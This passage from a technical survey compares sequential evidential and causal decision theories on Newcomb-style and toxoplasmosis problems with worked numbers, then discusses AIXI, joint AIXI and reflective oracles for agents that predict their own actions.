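Both then need rescaling to sum to one. With the second formula, percepts still change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, but its own planned actions don't. Proposition 7 doesn't rule this method out, because it concerns only the next percept. Even if an SCDT agent intervened on its whole policy at every step, each new step would start from a history in which the previous action was an ordinary event.

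An SCDT agent that has petted the kitten and accepts the statistics reasonably believes at step 2 that it is probably infected. The mistake is to use that later belief at step 1 to measure the effect of petting. An agent that only conditions can do this safely. If it supposes that it will pet the kitten, its probability of infection is 0.8, and the average of the probabilities it might hold tomorrow is also 0.8. An SCDT agent that supposes do(pet) starts with a probability of 0.5 and expects to hold a probability of 0.8 tomorrow, although all it will have learned by then is what it did.

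This also makes SCDT sensitive to information that the agent can't use. Replace the blank percept with the result of a test for the parasite, and let the following action still have no effect. If the test is 90% accurate and the agent pets the kitten, its probability of infection will be about 0.97 after a positive result and 0.31 after a negative one. Under do(pet), the two results are equally likely, so the average is about 0.64:

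| What the agent sees before the payoff | SCDT value of petting | SCDT value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7 | **−2** |
| A test that is right 90% of the time | −5.4 | **−3.6** |
| A test that is right 99% of the time | **−4.2** | −4.8 |
| Whether it is infected | **−4** | −5 |

The agent pets the kitten once the test is about 97% accurate. With a more accurate test, the action reveals less, so the causal weights used for the test result matter more. SAEDT values petting at −7 and leaving at −2, while treating every action as an intervention gives −4 for petting and −5 for leaving. These values are the same in every row because neither theory uses a test result that the agent can't act on.

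Everitt and colleagues' examples don't show the effect, because in each of their two-step problems the first action has probability 0.5 in every hidden state and so gives no evidence about the hidden state. The effect is present in Leike and Everitt's code, where the SCDT function weights each hidden state at step 2 by the probability of the first action in that state. That function would also return −7 and −2 for the delayed kitten problem.

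### Other ways to make CDT sequential

The nearest published argument seems to be in Ahmed's *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018), and it is directed against CDT itself. When a causal agent chooses, it ignores what each option is evidence for, but once it has chosen, it uses the evidence from that choice in its next decision. Ahmed uses this change to construct sequences of choices in which a CDT agent is guaranteed to lose.

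Spencer describes a problem of this kind in *An argument against causal decision theory*. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if the predictor expected it to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and at the start the agent thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely.

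| Choice, then bet | Box holds $50 | Box holds a debt | Average, before choosing | Average, after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, "right" | 75 | −125 | −25 | 55 |
| Opaque box, "wrong" | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, "right" | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Both boxes, "wrong" | 135 | −65 | 35 | −45 |

Spencer's causal agent reasons backwards. It knows that it will bet on "right" at the second stage, because by then it will think the predictor probably foresaw its own choice. But it values its present options using its present beliefs, which give −25 for the opaque box and −15 for both. It therefore takes both boxes and loses $15 for certain, although taking the opaque box and betting on "wrong" would have gained $25 for certain.

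An SCDT agent expects to make the same bet, but it takes its values from the last column. It compares 55 with −15 and takes only the opaque box. It avoids the sure loss because it treats its choice as favorable evidence about what the box contains. An agent that intervened on the whole plan would use the values from before the choice and prefer to take both boxes and bet on "wrong", which has a value of 35. All three agents use interventions and start with the same beliefs, but each follows a different plan.

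They also disagree about actions the agent has yet to take, as another of Spencer's examples shows. Entering Room 1 pays $35. Room 2 contains an envelope with $40 and two opaque boxes, A and B, with $100 between them. A predictor who likes to frustrate people put all $100 in A if it expected the agent to take B, and in B if it expected the agent to take A. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

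A causal agent in Room 2 won't take the envelope, because the expected amounts in A and B add up to 100, so at least one box must be worth 50 or more. Spencer's agent foresees that it will take a box and that the predictor will probably have foreseen which. Spencer illustrates this with a 40% chance that A holds all the money, a 40% chance that B does, and a 20% chance that the agent finds the money if it is all in one box. Room 2 is then worth 0.8 · 0.2 · 100 + 0.2 · 50 = 26, so the agent enters Room 1.

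An SCDT agent values its later choice as an intervention too. If entering Room 2 is no evidence about the prediction, it values each box at 50 and goes in. By Spencer's figures, it will leave with an average of $26. The methods compare as follows:

| | Kitten with delayed payoff | Boxes and bet | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCDT | Leave | Opaque box, "right" | Room 2 |
| Spencer's causal agent | Pet | Both boxes, "right" | Room 1 |
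| Intervening on the whole plan | Pet | Both boxes, "wrong" | Room 2 |

Each method therefore gives different answers. Spencer's version seems closest to what causal theorists usually have in mind. It evaluates the present action by what it would bring about, given a forecast of what the agent will actually do later, and delaying the payoff doesn't change the result.

It also has the sure loss, and opinions differ about how serious that is. Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong. Spencer also rejects CDT, but not because of the sure loss. Spencer compares the agent before and after its first choice to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do the best they can by their own beliefs but do badly together. Spencer objects instead to the choice between rooms. Spencer argues that a rational agent should always prefer a decision that offers a guaranteed $40 to one that can only pay $35, and a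 causal agent avoids Room 2 only because it knows how it would behave there.

Schwarz defends choosing step by step in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, on the grounds that an agent controls only its present action and should treat its future actions like those of another person. A better combination of choices is therefore irrelevant unless the agent can make all of them at once. This counts against intervening on the whole plan. In the betting problem, an agent that has just taken both boxes should think that the predictor probably foresaw this, which makes the bet on "wrong" worth −45. Schwarz makes the same point about a related problem, in which the best plan by causal standards stops being best once the agent has carried out the first part.

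An agent could stick to such a plan by never treating its own past actions as evidence. It would then be time consistent, but it would have to believe that the predictor had only an even chance of being right, even though it had been right 90% of the time. Halpern and Piermont avoid the issue in their theory of preferences over interventions, which also allows conditional actions of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B". They evaluate all actions, conditional or not, using one fixed probability distribution over background facts, so no action is ever evidence. But the "if" refers to conditions before any intervention, so an agent can't react to the results of its own earlier actions.

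Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, notes that looking at free evidence may be a symptom of a state that it doesn't cause, in which case both EDT and orthodox CDT may forbid looking. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, a 2024 article in *Theory and Decision*, argues that the assumptions used to charge CDT with inconsistency over time imply that every decision theory satisfying a certain pair of attractive postulates is inconsistent too. If so, a sure loss in a sequence of choices is weak evidence for EDT over CDT. The delayed kitten is a different problem, because only one of the agent's actions has any effect and the agent has no later choice to regret.

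### Copies of the same program

Everitt and colleagues concede that SAEDT, SPEDT and SCDT all leave out a connection that matters to embedded agents. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that runs the same source code. The opponent defects if and only if the agent does. Neither action causes the other, so a causal graph has no arrow for this connection, and the formalism omits it.

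A modeller can imitate the connection by adding a hidden state that influences both players. SAEDT would then treat its own cooperation as evidence that the opponent cooperates, while SCDT would still ignore that evidence when choosing its next action. But the modeller has to supply the correlation as a number, because none of the three theories derives it from the fact that the programs are identical. An agent that read its opponent's code and found that it matched its own would have no rule for turning that into a probability.

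Everitt and colleagues mention timeless decision theory and the related updateless decision theory as attempts to represent agents of this kind, but say that neither had yet been explicitly formalised. A later post, *Operationalizing FDT*, tries to define a "logical do-operator" for functional decision theory, which belongs to the same family. The operator would act on a graph whose arrows represent logical dependence as well as physical causes. The post describes a difficulty that the ordinary do-operator doesn't have. An agent can't observe the physical effects of an action before taking it, but it may already see logical effects. For example, an agent that looks into a transparent box filled by someone who ran its program sees something that depends on a decision it hasn't yet made.

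## Five test problems worked through with numbers

Everitt and colleagues ran their three sequential theories on five small problems. Two are the one-step versions of Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis problem. The other three add an earlier choice: whether to sign a contract, look into the opaque box or see a doctor. An SAEDT agent conditions on its next action, an SPEDT agent also conditions on its planned later ones, and an SCDT agent intervenes on its next action. They choose as follows:

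| | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Newcomb with precommitment | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, two boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

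The two evidential theories disagree only on the doctor problem, and that disagreement depends on the probability of an action that has no effect.

### A contract for $300,000

Before the predictor guesses, the agent may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The fine is larger than the $1,000 in the second box, so someone who has signed does best to take one box. The model assumes that the predictor then expects one-boxing and fills the opaque box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the four possible plans have these values:

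| Plan | SAEDT and SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, one box | 700,000 | **700,000** |
| Sign, two boxes | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, one box | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Refuse, two boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |

An evidential agent already expects to take one box and find the million, so it would pay at most $10,000 for the contract. An SCDT agent would pay up to $499,000 before the predictor guesses, but nothing afterward, because the contract would then only take away its best option.

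The figure of 501,000 assumes that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty if the agent refuses to sign. If the probability of a full box is p, refusing and taking both boxes is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000p to SCDT. Signing is better only if

700,000 > 1,000 + 1,000,000p, or p < 0.699

The theory doesn't specify p. Everitt and colleagues explain that the SCDT agent signs because it knows it favours two-boxing, but their calculation doesn't use that knowledge. If the agent expected the predictor to foresee its two-boxing, it would set p at 0.01, value refusal at $11,000 and pay up to $989,000 for the contract. If it instead based p on a population in which four out of five people take one box, p would be about 0.79, and the agent would refuse the contract, take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000.

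Whether evidential agents sign depends on the predictor's accuracy. Refusing and one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 times that accuracy, so they also sign if the predictor is right less than 70% of the time.

### Looking into the box

In the next problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, and looking is free. An agent that looks can respond to what it sees, so there are six plans:

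| Plan | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, one box | 500,000 | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Look, two boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 | **501,000** |
| Don't look, one box | **990,000** | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 | **501,000** |
| Look, one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

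SPEDT values the first plan so highly because it conditions on taking one box whatever the agent sees, and 99% of the runs that fit this plan have a full box. But an SPEDT agent can't adopt the plan, because the agent would take both boxes after seeing the contents, as in the transparent version of the problem. So the only time-consistent plan that starts with looking is to take both boxes.

That plan is worth $501,000 under SAEDT and $11,000 under SPEDT, and not looking is worth $990,000 under both. An SAEDT agent would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid seeing the contents, and an SPEDT agent up to $979,000. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a version called Viewcomb, in which looking is free and not looking costs a fee. Wells calculates that an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look if the predictor is right 90% of the time. SPEDT gives the same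 figure ($900,000 − $101,000), but SAEDT gives only $399,000. Wells's agent reasons that if it looks, it will take both boxes, and that the predictor will probably have foreseen this. An SAEDT agent also knows that it will take both boxes, but doesn't use that fact when it forecasts what it will see.

This difference disappears when the predictor also foresees whether the agent will pay not to look, as in the Optional Newcomb problem from Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024). We can model this by having agents look with probability 0.99 when the box is empty and 0.01 when it is full. Looking is then itself evidence that the box is empty, and SAEDT also values it at 11,000.

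### The doctor and the kitten

In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, half the agents are infected. Seeing the doctor lowers an agent's payoff by 4 and removes any parasite before it does harm. Among agents that don't see the doctor, a healthy one always meets a kitten, but an infected one does so with probability 0.2. An infected agent that doesn't meet a kitten falls ill at once and loses 10. An agent that meets a kitten pets it with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. Petting adds 1, and an infected agent then falls ill anyway.

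Take SAEDT first. An agent that skips the doctor falls ill without seeing a kitten with probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, and meets one with probability 0.6. If it leaves the kitten alone, its probability of infection is

(0.5 · 0.2 · 0.2) / (0.5 · 0.2 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8) = 0.02/0.42 = 1/21

Leaving is therefore worth −10/21, or about −0.48. Petting would raise the probability of infection to 4/9 and be worth about −3.44. Skipping the doctor has a total value of

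0.4 · (−10) + 0.6 · (−10/21) = −4.29

which is slightly worse than the doctor's fee.

The paper reports SCDT's choices here but omits the values. An SCDT agent that meets a kitten has a 1/6 chance of being infected, because infected agents rarely meet one. The agent doesn't treat petting as further evidence of infection, so it pets the kitten and expects a utility of 1 − 10/6 = −0.67. Skipping the doctor has an expected utility of 0.4 · (−10) + 0.6 · (−0.67) = −4.4, so this agent sees the doctor too.

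SPEDT also conditions on the plan to leave a kitten alone. In the paper's calculation, this reduces the probability of falling ill without seeing a kitten from 0.4 to 10/31, or about 0.32. (One line of the appendix prints 20/31, but the probability of the other branch is 21/31, and the paper's final sum uses 10/31.) The value of skipping is then

10/31 · (−10) + 21/31 · (−10/21) = −110/31 = −3.55

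This is better than −4, so the SPEDT agent stays away from the doctor.

The doctor's fee of 4 falls in the narrow range, between 3.55 and 4.29, where SAEDT and SPEDT disagree. If half the agents are infected whichever theory they follow, those who skip the doctor and leave kittens alone average −5, so the SPEDT agent's forecast is too optimistic.

### An action that does nothing

Every run of the model has two steps, so an agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still takes a second action. A comment in Leike and Everitt's notebook calls such actions "empty" because they change nothing. But an SPEDT policy must specify an action for every history, and the agent conditions on taking it.

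Let q be the probability that an agent in this position takes the empty action that its policy names. The paper's sums use q = 1/2. Conditioning on the policy therefore discards half of the runs in which the agent falls ill early, for a reason that has nothing to do with the parasite. For any q, SPEDT values skipping the doctor at

−10 · P(infected | policy) = −10 · (0.02 + 0.4q) / (0.42 + 0.4q)

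The paper doesn't vary q, but its other numbers are enough to fill in a table:

| q | P(infected), given the policy | Value of skipping the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −3.55 |
| 0.62 | 0.40 | −4.00 |
| 1 | 0.51 | −5.12 |

Setting q to 1 means the sick agent has no second choice, which seems the most natural model of the story. Under SPEDT, the agent then sees the doctor, as it does under the other two theories.

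Everitt and colleagues explain SPEDT's choice differently. They say the agent knows that it would leave a kitten alone and takes this as evidence that it is healthy. But at q = 1, the policy is very weak evidence of *infection*. An agent that never meets a kitten fits the policy automatically. Among infected agents, 80% never meet a kitten and another 4% meet one and leave it alone, so 84% fit the policy, compared with 80% of healthy agents. In the paper's calculation, the evidence of health comes entirely from the empty action.

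The explanation would work if the agent conditioned on a disposition, meaning what it *would* do if a kitten appeared. Infected agents are disposed to leave kittens alone with probability 0.2 and healthy ones with probability 0.8. An agent disposed to leave kittens alone has a 0.2 chance of infection, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. Setting q to 0.2 gives the same result, as if each empty action revealed what the agent would have done with a kitten. SPEDT's definition uses only the actions in a run, so the modeller would have to build this in.

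The agent can also affect q by choosing which empty action to plan. Suppose it would take one of them with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Skipping the doctor is then worth −4.87 if it plans the likely one and −1.30 if it plans the unlikely one. Everitt and colleagues rely on time consistency to rule out most tricks of this kind, such as planning improbable actions for rainy days, but it doesn't help here because the two empty actions are equally good.

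Two complete policies meet the definition of time consistency. In the first, the agent sees the doctor, but would take the likely empty action if it had skipped the doctor and fallen ill. In the second, it skips the doctor and takes the unlikely empty action if it falls ill. The second policy has the higher value. Whenever there are two empty actions, at least one has a probability of 1/2 or less, so an SPEDT agent that breaks ties in its own favour never values skipping the doctor below −3.55. With ten equally likely empty actions, it values skipping at −1.30. An agent could therefore skip the doctor just because it has more empty actions available.

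Isaacs and Levinstein distinguish two ways of managing the news. They think paying not to look in Optional Newcomb is at least understandable, because it stops a later self from doing what the present self considers a mistake. Their Torture problem has no later mistake to prevent. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. They then show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory between them. The light is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% after heads. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well. Paying can't affect the coin, but it makes a red light weaker evidence of tails, so Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that under EDT he should pay.

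They acknowledge that this depends on a disputed rule for updating beliefs when one doesn't know which round it is. SPEDT's empty action has the same fault even without memory loss, and the agent can miss its treatment as a result. SAEDT avoids the problem because it forecasts each percept from the action just before it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on SAEDT. It leaves policy-evidential theory aside for other reasons, describing it as hard to formalise in the paper's sequential setting and not closely related to current foundation prediction models.

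### What counts as winning

Everitt and colleagues hold that an agent should win, even if this takes "crazy decisions", and they count one-boxing and petting the kitten as the winning moves. These judgements seem to use different standards. One-boxing wins if we compare average payoffs, since one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. By that comparison, leaving the kitten alone also wins, since agents who pet it average −7 and agents who don't average −2. Petting wins only if we hold the infection fixed and ask what petting adds. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) gives that causal reason, calling petting the correct answer because the decision doesn't affect whether anyone is infected. Two-boxing also wins if we hold the contents of the box fixed in the same way.

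One way to make the judgements consistent is to compare agents by the theory they follow instead of by what they do. The predictor responds to an agent's theory, so evidential agents find the million and causal agents don't. Infection doesn't depend on the theory, so half of each group is infected, and evidential agents average −5 while causal agents average −4. This comparison supports both verdicts, but it requires dropping the assumption that infected agents pet kittens more often, which was EDT's reason for not petting.

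It also explains an odd entry in the paper. Everitt and colleagues say the winning move in the looking problem is to be indifferent to looking and take one box. An agent that does this will occasionally look, see that the box is empty, take it anyway and leave $1,000 behind. The agent wins only in the sense that agents disposed to act this way usually find the box full.

A causal theorist can accept all these averages and deny that they measure rationality. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". But he regretfully concludes that one-boxers don't have to accept this as a neutral point. Suppose a predictor announces that he will put a million in the box for anyone he expects to make the *evidentially* irrational choice. The announcement makes that choice evidentially rational, so the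 story contradicts itself. Someone who follows EDT can never be sure in advance that the evidentially irrational choice will be the richly rewarded one, so the two sides are at a standoff.

Wells asks whether the agents had equal opportunities. In a problem called Bluecomb, the opaque box contains the million if an observer judged that the agent has blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box get richer than green-eyed people who take two, but nobody would conclude that taking one box was wise. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, and offers a fair problem in which evidential agents do worse than causal agents.

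A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gains the agent nothing. A reliable predictor has guessed which the agent will do and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the guess was "free", and off if it holds the bill and the guess was "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin decides whether the light is on. Looking at the light is free, but choosing without looking costs $2,000.

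Suppose the predictor is almost always right. If the light is on, paying $3,000 for the box is evidence that the predictor expected it, which is possible only if the box holds the cheque. Paying is therefore worth $3,000, while taking the box for free is worth about $2,667 because the box might hold the bill. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. So an evidential agent that looks pays for the box whatever it sees, and Wells's evidential agent spends $2,000 to avoid looking.

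Wells doesn't consider the sequential theories, but we can run them on this problem. If looking is no evidence about the guess, and both guesses start out equally likely, the results are:

| | Choice | Value it expects | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEDT | Look, then pay for the box | −333 | −2,000 |
| SPEDT | Spend $2,000 not to look, take the box for free | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| SCDT | Look, take the box for free | 1,000 | 1,000 |

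SPEDT makes the same choice as Wells's evidential agent. SAEDT does worse because it expects the light to be on half the time, although it knows that it will pay for the box. When it pays, the light is on only a quarter of the time. SPEDT forecasts better here because it conditions on its later actions, though doing so misled it in the doctor problem.

A defender of EDT might reply that these agents lose money only because they can't commit to a plan. If they could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, they would. Wells answers that the causal agents can't commit either, and they still end up with more money. That answer seems right, but it doesn't settle which comparisons between agents are fair.

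Schwarz argues in a blog post, *Why ain'cha rich?* (also the title of Lewis's paper), that nobody can settle this without begging the question. Comparing winnings is relevant only if the agents face the same choice. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, counts choices as the same when the agents have the same information. Schwarz requires that the facts outside the agents' control be the same, including the contents of the box. One-boxers do better by Ahmed's standard, and two-boxers do better by Schwarz's.

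In Frank Arntzenius's betting example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether it will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. CDT recommends the Yankees. Over many games, the evidential agent loses an average of 70 cents a bet and the causal agent gains 70 cents. Ahmed replies that the agent knows at each decision whether it will win, and that the Red Sox bet has the better return given that knowledge. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, also argue that the example is subtly incoherent.

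*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow, 2019) explores how holding the circumstances fixed also leads to difficulties, through a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more over the same series of boxes. By this test, one-boxing is irrational. But suppose there are two doors, one black and one white, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever door he expects the agent not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in the same games. The same is true with the colours reversed, so both choices are irrational by this test. The two-boxer eventually stops comparing how much people win and instead compares how much wealth their choices create.

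## Universal agents that predict their own actions

In the test problems, the agents already knew the probabilities they needed, such as the predictor's error rate. A universal agent starts without this knowledge and must learn how its world works from its history alone. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No program can run AIXI, but theorists use it as an ideal for comparing other agents. Several theorists have modified AIXI so that it also predicts its own actions. Some of the modified agents are evidential, and others remain causal.

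### AIXI's mixture of environments

AIXI considers roughly every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment νᵢ gives probabilities for percepts when the agent feeds in its actions. AIXI assigns νᵢ a prior weight wᵢ, which is larger for shorter programs, and adds up the results:

P_AIXI(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · νᵢ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The actions to the right of the double bar are inputs, so an environment assigns probabilities only to the percepts on the left. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in this mixture. At each step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

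Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as dualistic, like Alexei with his video game. No environment in the mixture can alter AIXI's program, and none of them gives a probability that AIXI would act as it did. After some history, the weight of νᵢ is proportional to

wᵢ · Πₖ νᵢ(eₖ | hₖaₖ)

where k runs over the past steps and hₖ is the history before step k. Only percepts change the weights, so AIXI's actions are never evidence.

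Suppose the mixture for the kitten problem contains two environments, "infected" and "healthy", with equal weight. AIXI gives infection a probability of 0.5 whatever it does, so it pets the kitten. Unlike SCDT, it would still pet the kitten if the payoff came a step later, so it corresponds to the method that treats every action as an intervention.

AIXI can still learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it has tried both choices over ten rounds, with newly filled boxes each time, and the predictor was right in every round. One environment fills the opaque box by tossing a coin, and another makes the payoff match the action 99% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the second environment by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so ten rounds multiply them by about 900. AIXI will now take one box, because it can represent any regular connection between its actions and later percepts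 only as an effect of the actions.

### Joint AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his exposition of AIXI, Hutter suggested the alternative of treating actions as random too and then conditioning on them. Wyeth and Hutter developed this into an agent they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses generate the whole history, both actions and percepts, and it predicts the next percept by conditioning on the history so far and the action it is considering.

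The two agents therefore give a hypothesis different weights when they consider an action a after history h:

AIXI: wᵢ · Πₖ νᵢ(eₖ | hₖaₖ)

Joint AIXI: wᵢ · Πₖ νᵢ(aₖ | hₖ) · νᵢ(eₖ | hₖaₖ) · νᵢ(a | h)

Both need rescaling to sum to one. (The paper's formula for the second omits the prior weight wᵢ, but its derivation includes it.) The extra factors are the probabilities, under the hypothesis, of the agent's past actions and of the one under consideration. A hypothesis under which the agent is likely to do a gains weight when the agent considers a. Joint AIXI is thus a form of SAEDT, which conditions on the next action only. In the kitten problem, petting is more probable under the "infected" hypothesis than under the "healthy" one, so joint AIXI gets the evidential values and doesn't pet the kitten.

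An agent can predict its own actions without being evidential in this way. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a mixture that draws the agent's policy and the environment independently, so the prior weight of each pair is the product of their individual weights. An action then changes the weights of the policies but not those of the environments, and the forecast of percepts is the same as AIXI's, up to a constant factor. An action is evidence about the world only if some hypotheses connect the two, as the parasite does.

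### An environment that repeats the action

Unlike with the agents in the earlier sections, the true history may not match any hypothesis in Joint AIXI's mixture. A program can at least approximate each hypothesis from below, but Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation over all of them, which is harder to compute. Since little can be guaranteed about these actions, Wyeth and Hutter treat them as if an adversary had picked them.

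One test of the joint mixture uses about the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. A 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence implies that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture never learns this rule. Infinitely often, the probability it assigns to the correct next digit is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. The probability of the whole sequence of percepts therefore goes to zero. If the probability for the next digit fell to 0.9 a hundred times, the probability of the whole sequence would already be below 0.00003.

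AIXI doesn't have this problem. Its mixture includes the environment that repeats the action, with some prior weight w. That environment predicts every percept correctly, so AIXI's probability for the whole run never falls below w. One mixture dominates another if its probabilities are always at least some fixed fraction of the other's, so the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate the joint one either.

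Some of the joint mixture's programs stop producing output, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. The rest is the probability that the interaction ends. The usual repair, Solomonoff normalisation, divides each digit's probability by the total for both digits. If the mixture gives 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.001 to the wrong one, the normalised probability of the correct digit is 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. A second theorem from the 2011 paper implies that this normalised probability converges to 1 in this environment for every sequence of actions, including the adversary's. The mixture must therefore have failed because it assigned the missing probability to the interaction ending, not to the wrong digit.

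More generally, Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture learns any deterministic environment in its class if the interaction never ends. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept converges to 1, whatever the actions are. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

Even the positive result covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. An agent could predict all of these perfectly and still be wrong about the actions it avoids, like the agent that always took the $5 box. AIXI has this difficulty too. Kim and Lee cite a proof that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, is guaranteed to end up within 0.2 of the best achievable value in every environment, where values range from 0 to 1.

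It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce the adversary's actions. That sequence can't be computable, but joint AIXI's choices may not be computable either, so uncomputability doesn't rule this out. In the environment that repeats the action, an agent that behaves well outputs 1 forever, which is a computable sequence that the joint mixture learns to predict. The theorem could therefore apply to joint AIXI there only if it were already behaving badly. Wyeth (2025), announcing the paper, wrote that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and hadn't found one. The paper supplies part of an argument for that conclusion, but it doesn't show that joint AIXI fails.

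### Evidential hypotheses, scored by their percepts

Joint AIXI first mixes its hypotheses and then conditions on the action. Wyeth and Hutter point out that one could instead condition each hypothesis on the actions first and then mix the resulting percept forecasts. The weights then have the same form as AIXI's, wᵢ · Πₖ νᵢ(eₖ | hₖaₖ), but each νᵢ is a hypothesis about the whole history.

These hypotheses include Joint AIXI's mixture and the combination of AIXI's mixture with any suitable policy, so the new mixture dominates both. Wyeth and Hutter call the new mixture "rather fascinating" because it seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, but updates those weights by CDT's standards.

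For example, suppose an evidential hypothesis gives infection a probability of 0.8 after petting, and a causal one gives it 0.5. If the agent pets the kitten and turns out to be infected, the odds shift towards the evidential hypothesis by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The petting itself doesn't change the odds, even if one hypothesis had given it a very low probability. The agent can therefore learn from experience to use evidential forecasts, but only if they predict its percepts better than causal ones do.

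### How reflective oracles close the gap

Normalisation fixes the missing probability, but joint AIXI's choices can still be outside its hypothesis class. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain why in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. A predictor that considers every program has to compute each one's next output without getting stuck on programs that run forever. To do this it needs a halting oracle, an idealised device that determines whether a program will ever stop. But the oracle works only for ordinary programs, and a predictor that uses it is no longer one. Fallenstein and colleagues note that AIXI can't accurately model a game against another AIXI for the same reason.

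A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea to give game theory a foundation in which players are an ordinary part of the environment. Each question specifies a program, an input, an output and a number p. The oracle answers yes if the program produces that output on that input with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

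The random answers avoid the usual paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output "left" with probability above 1/2, then outputs "right" if the answer is yes and "left" if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer to this query will be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs "left" with probability exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed.

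A program can find any output probability to any precision by querying the oracle with different values of p. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth. When a program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to its possible outputs so that the total is 1. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that such oracles exist for any finite set of outputs, whereas the original construction allowed only two.

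Reflective AIXI replaces the programs in AIXI's mixture with programs that can consult the oracle. The agent uses the oracle to compare the values of its actions, so it is itself such a program. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that the optimal policy for a broad range of priors over these environments can be computed with the oracle. The environments can therefore contain other agents as powerful as this one. A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to what actually happens, which a Bayesian agent needs in order to learn to predict its percepts. The oracle may answer at random when two actions have equal value, so the agent has to accept random choices between them.

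Leike and colleagues also found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. Nobody can tell at any stage how close the guesses are. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI is limit-computable only if one settles for nearly optimal actions. Closing the gap between the agent and its hypotheses therefore also makes the agent easier to approximate.

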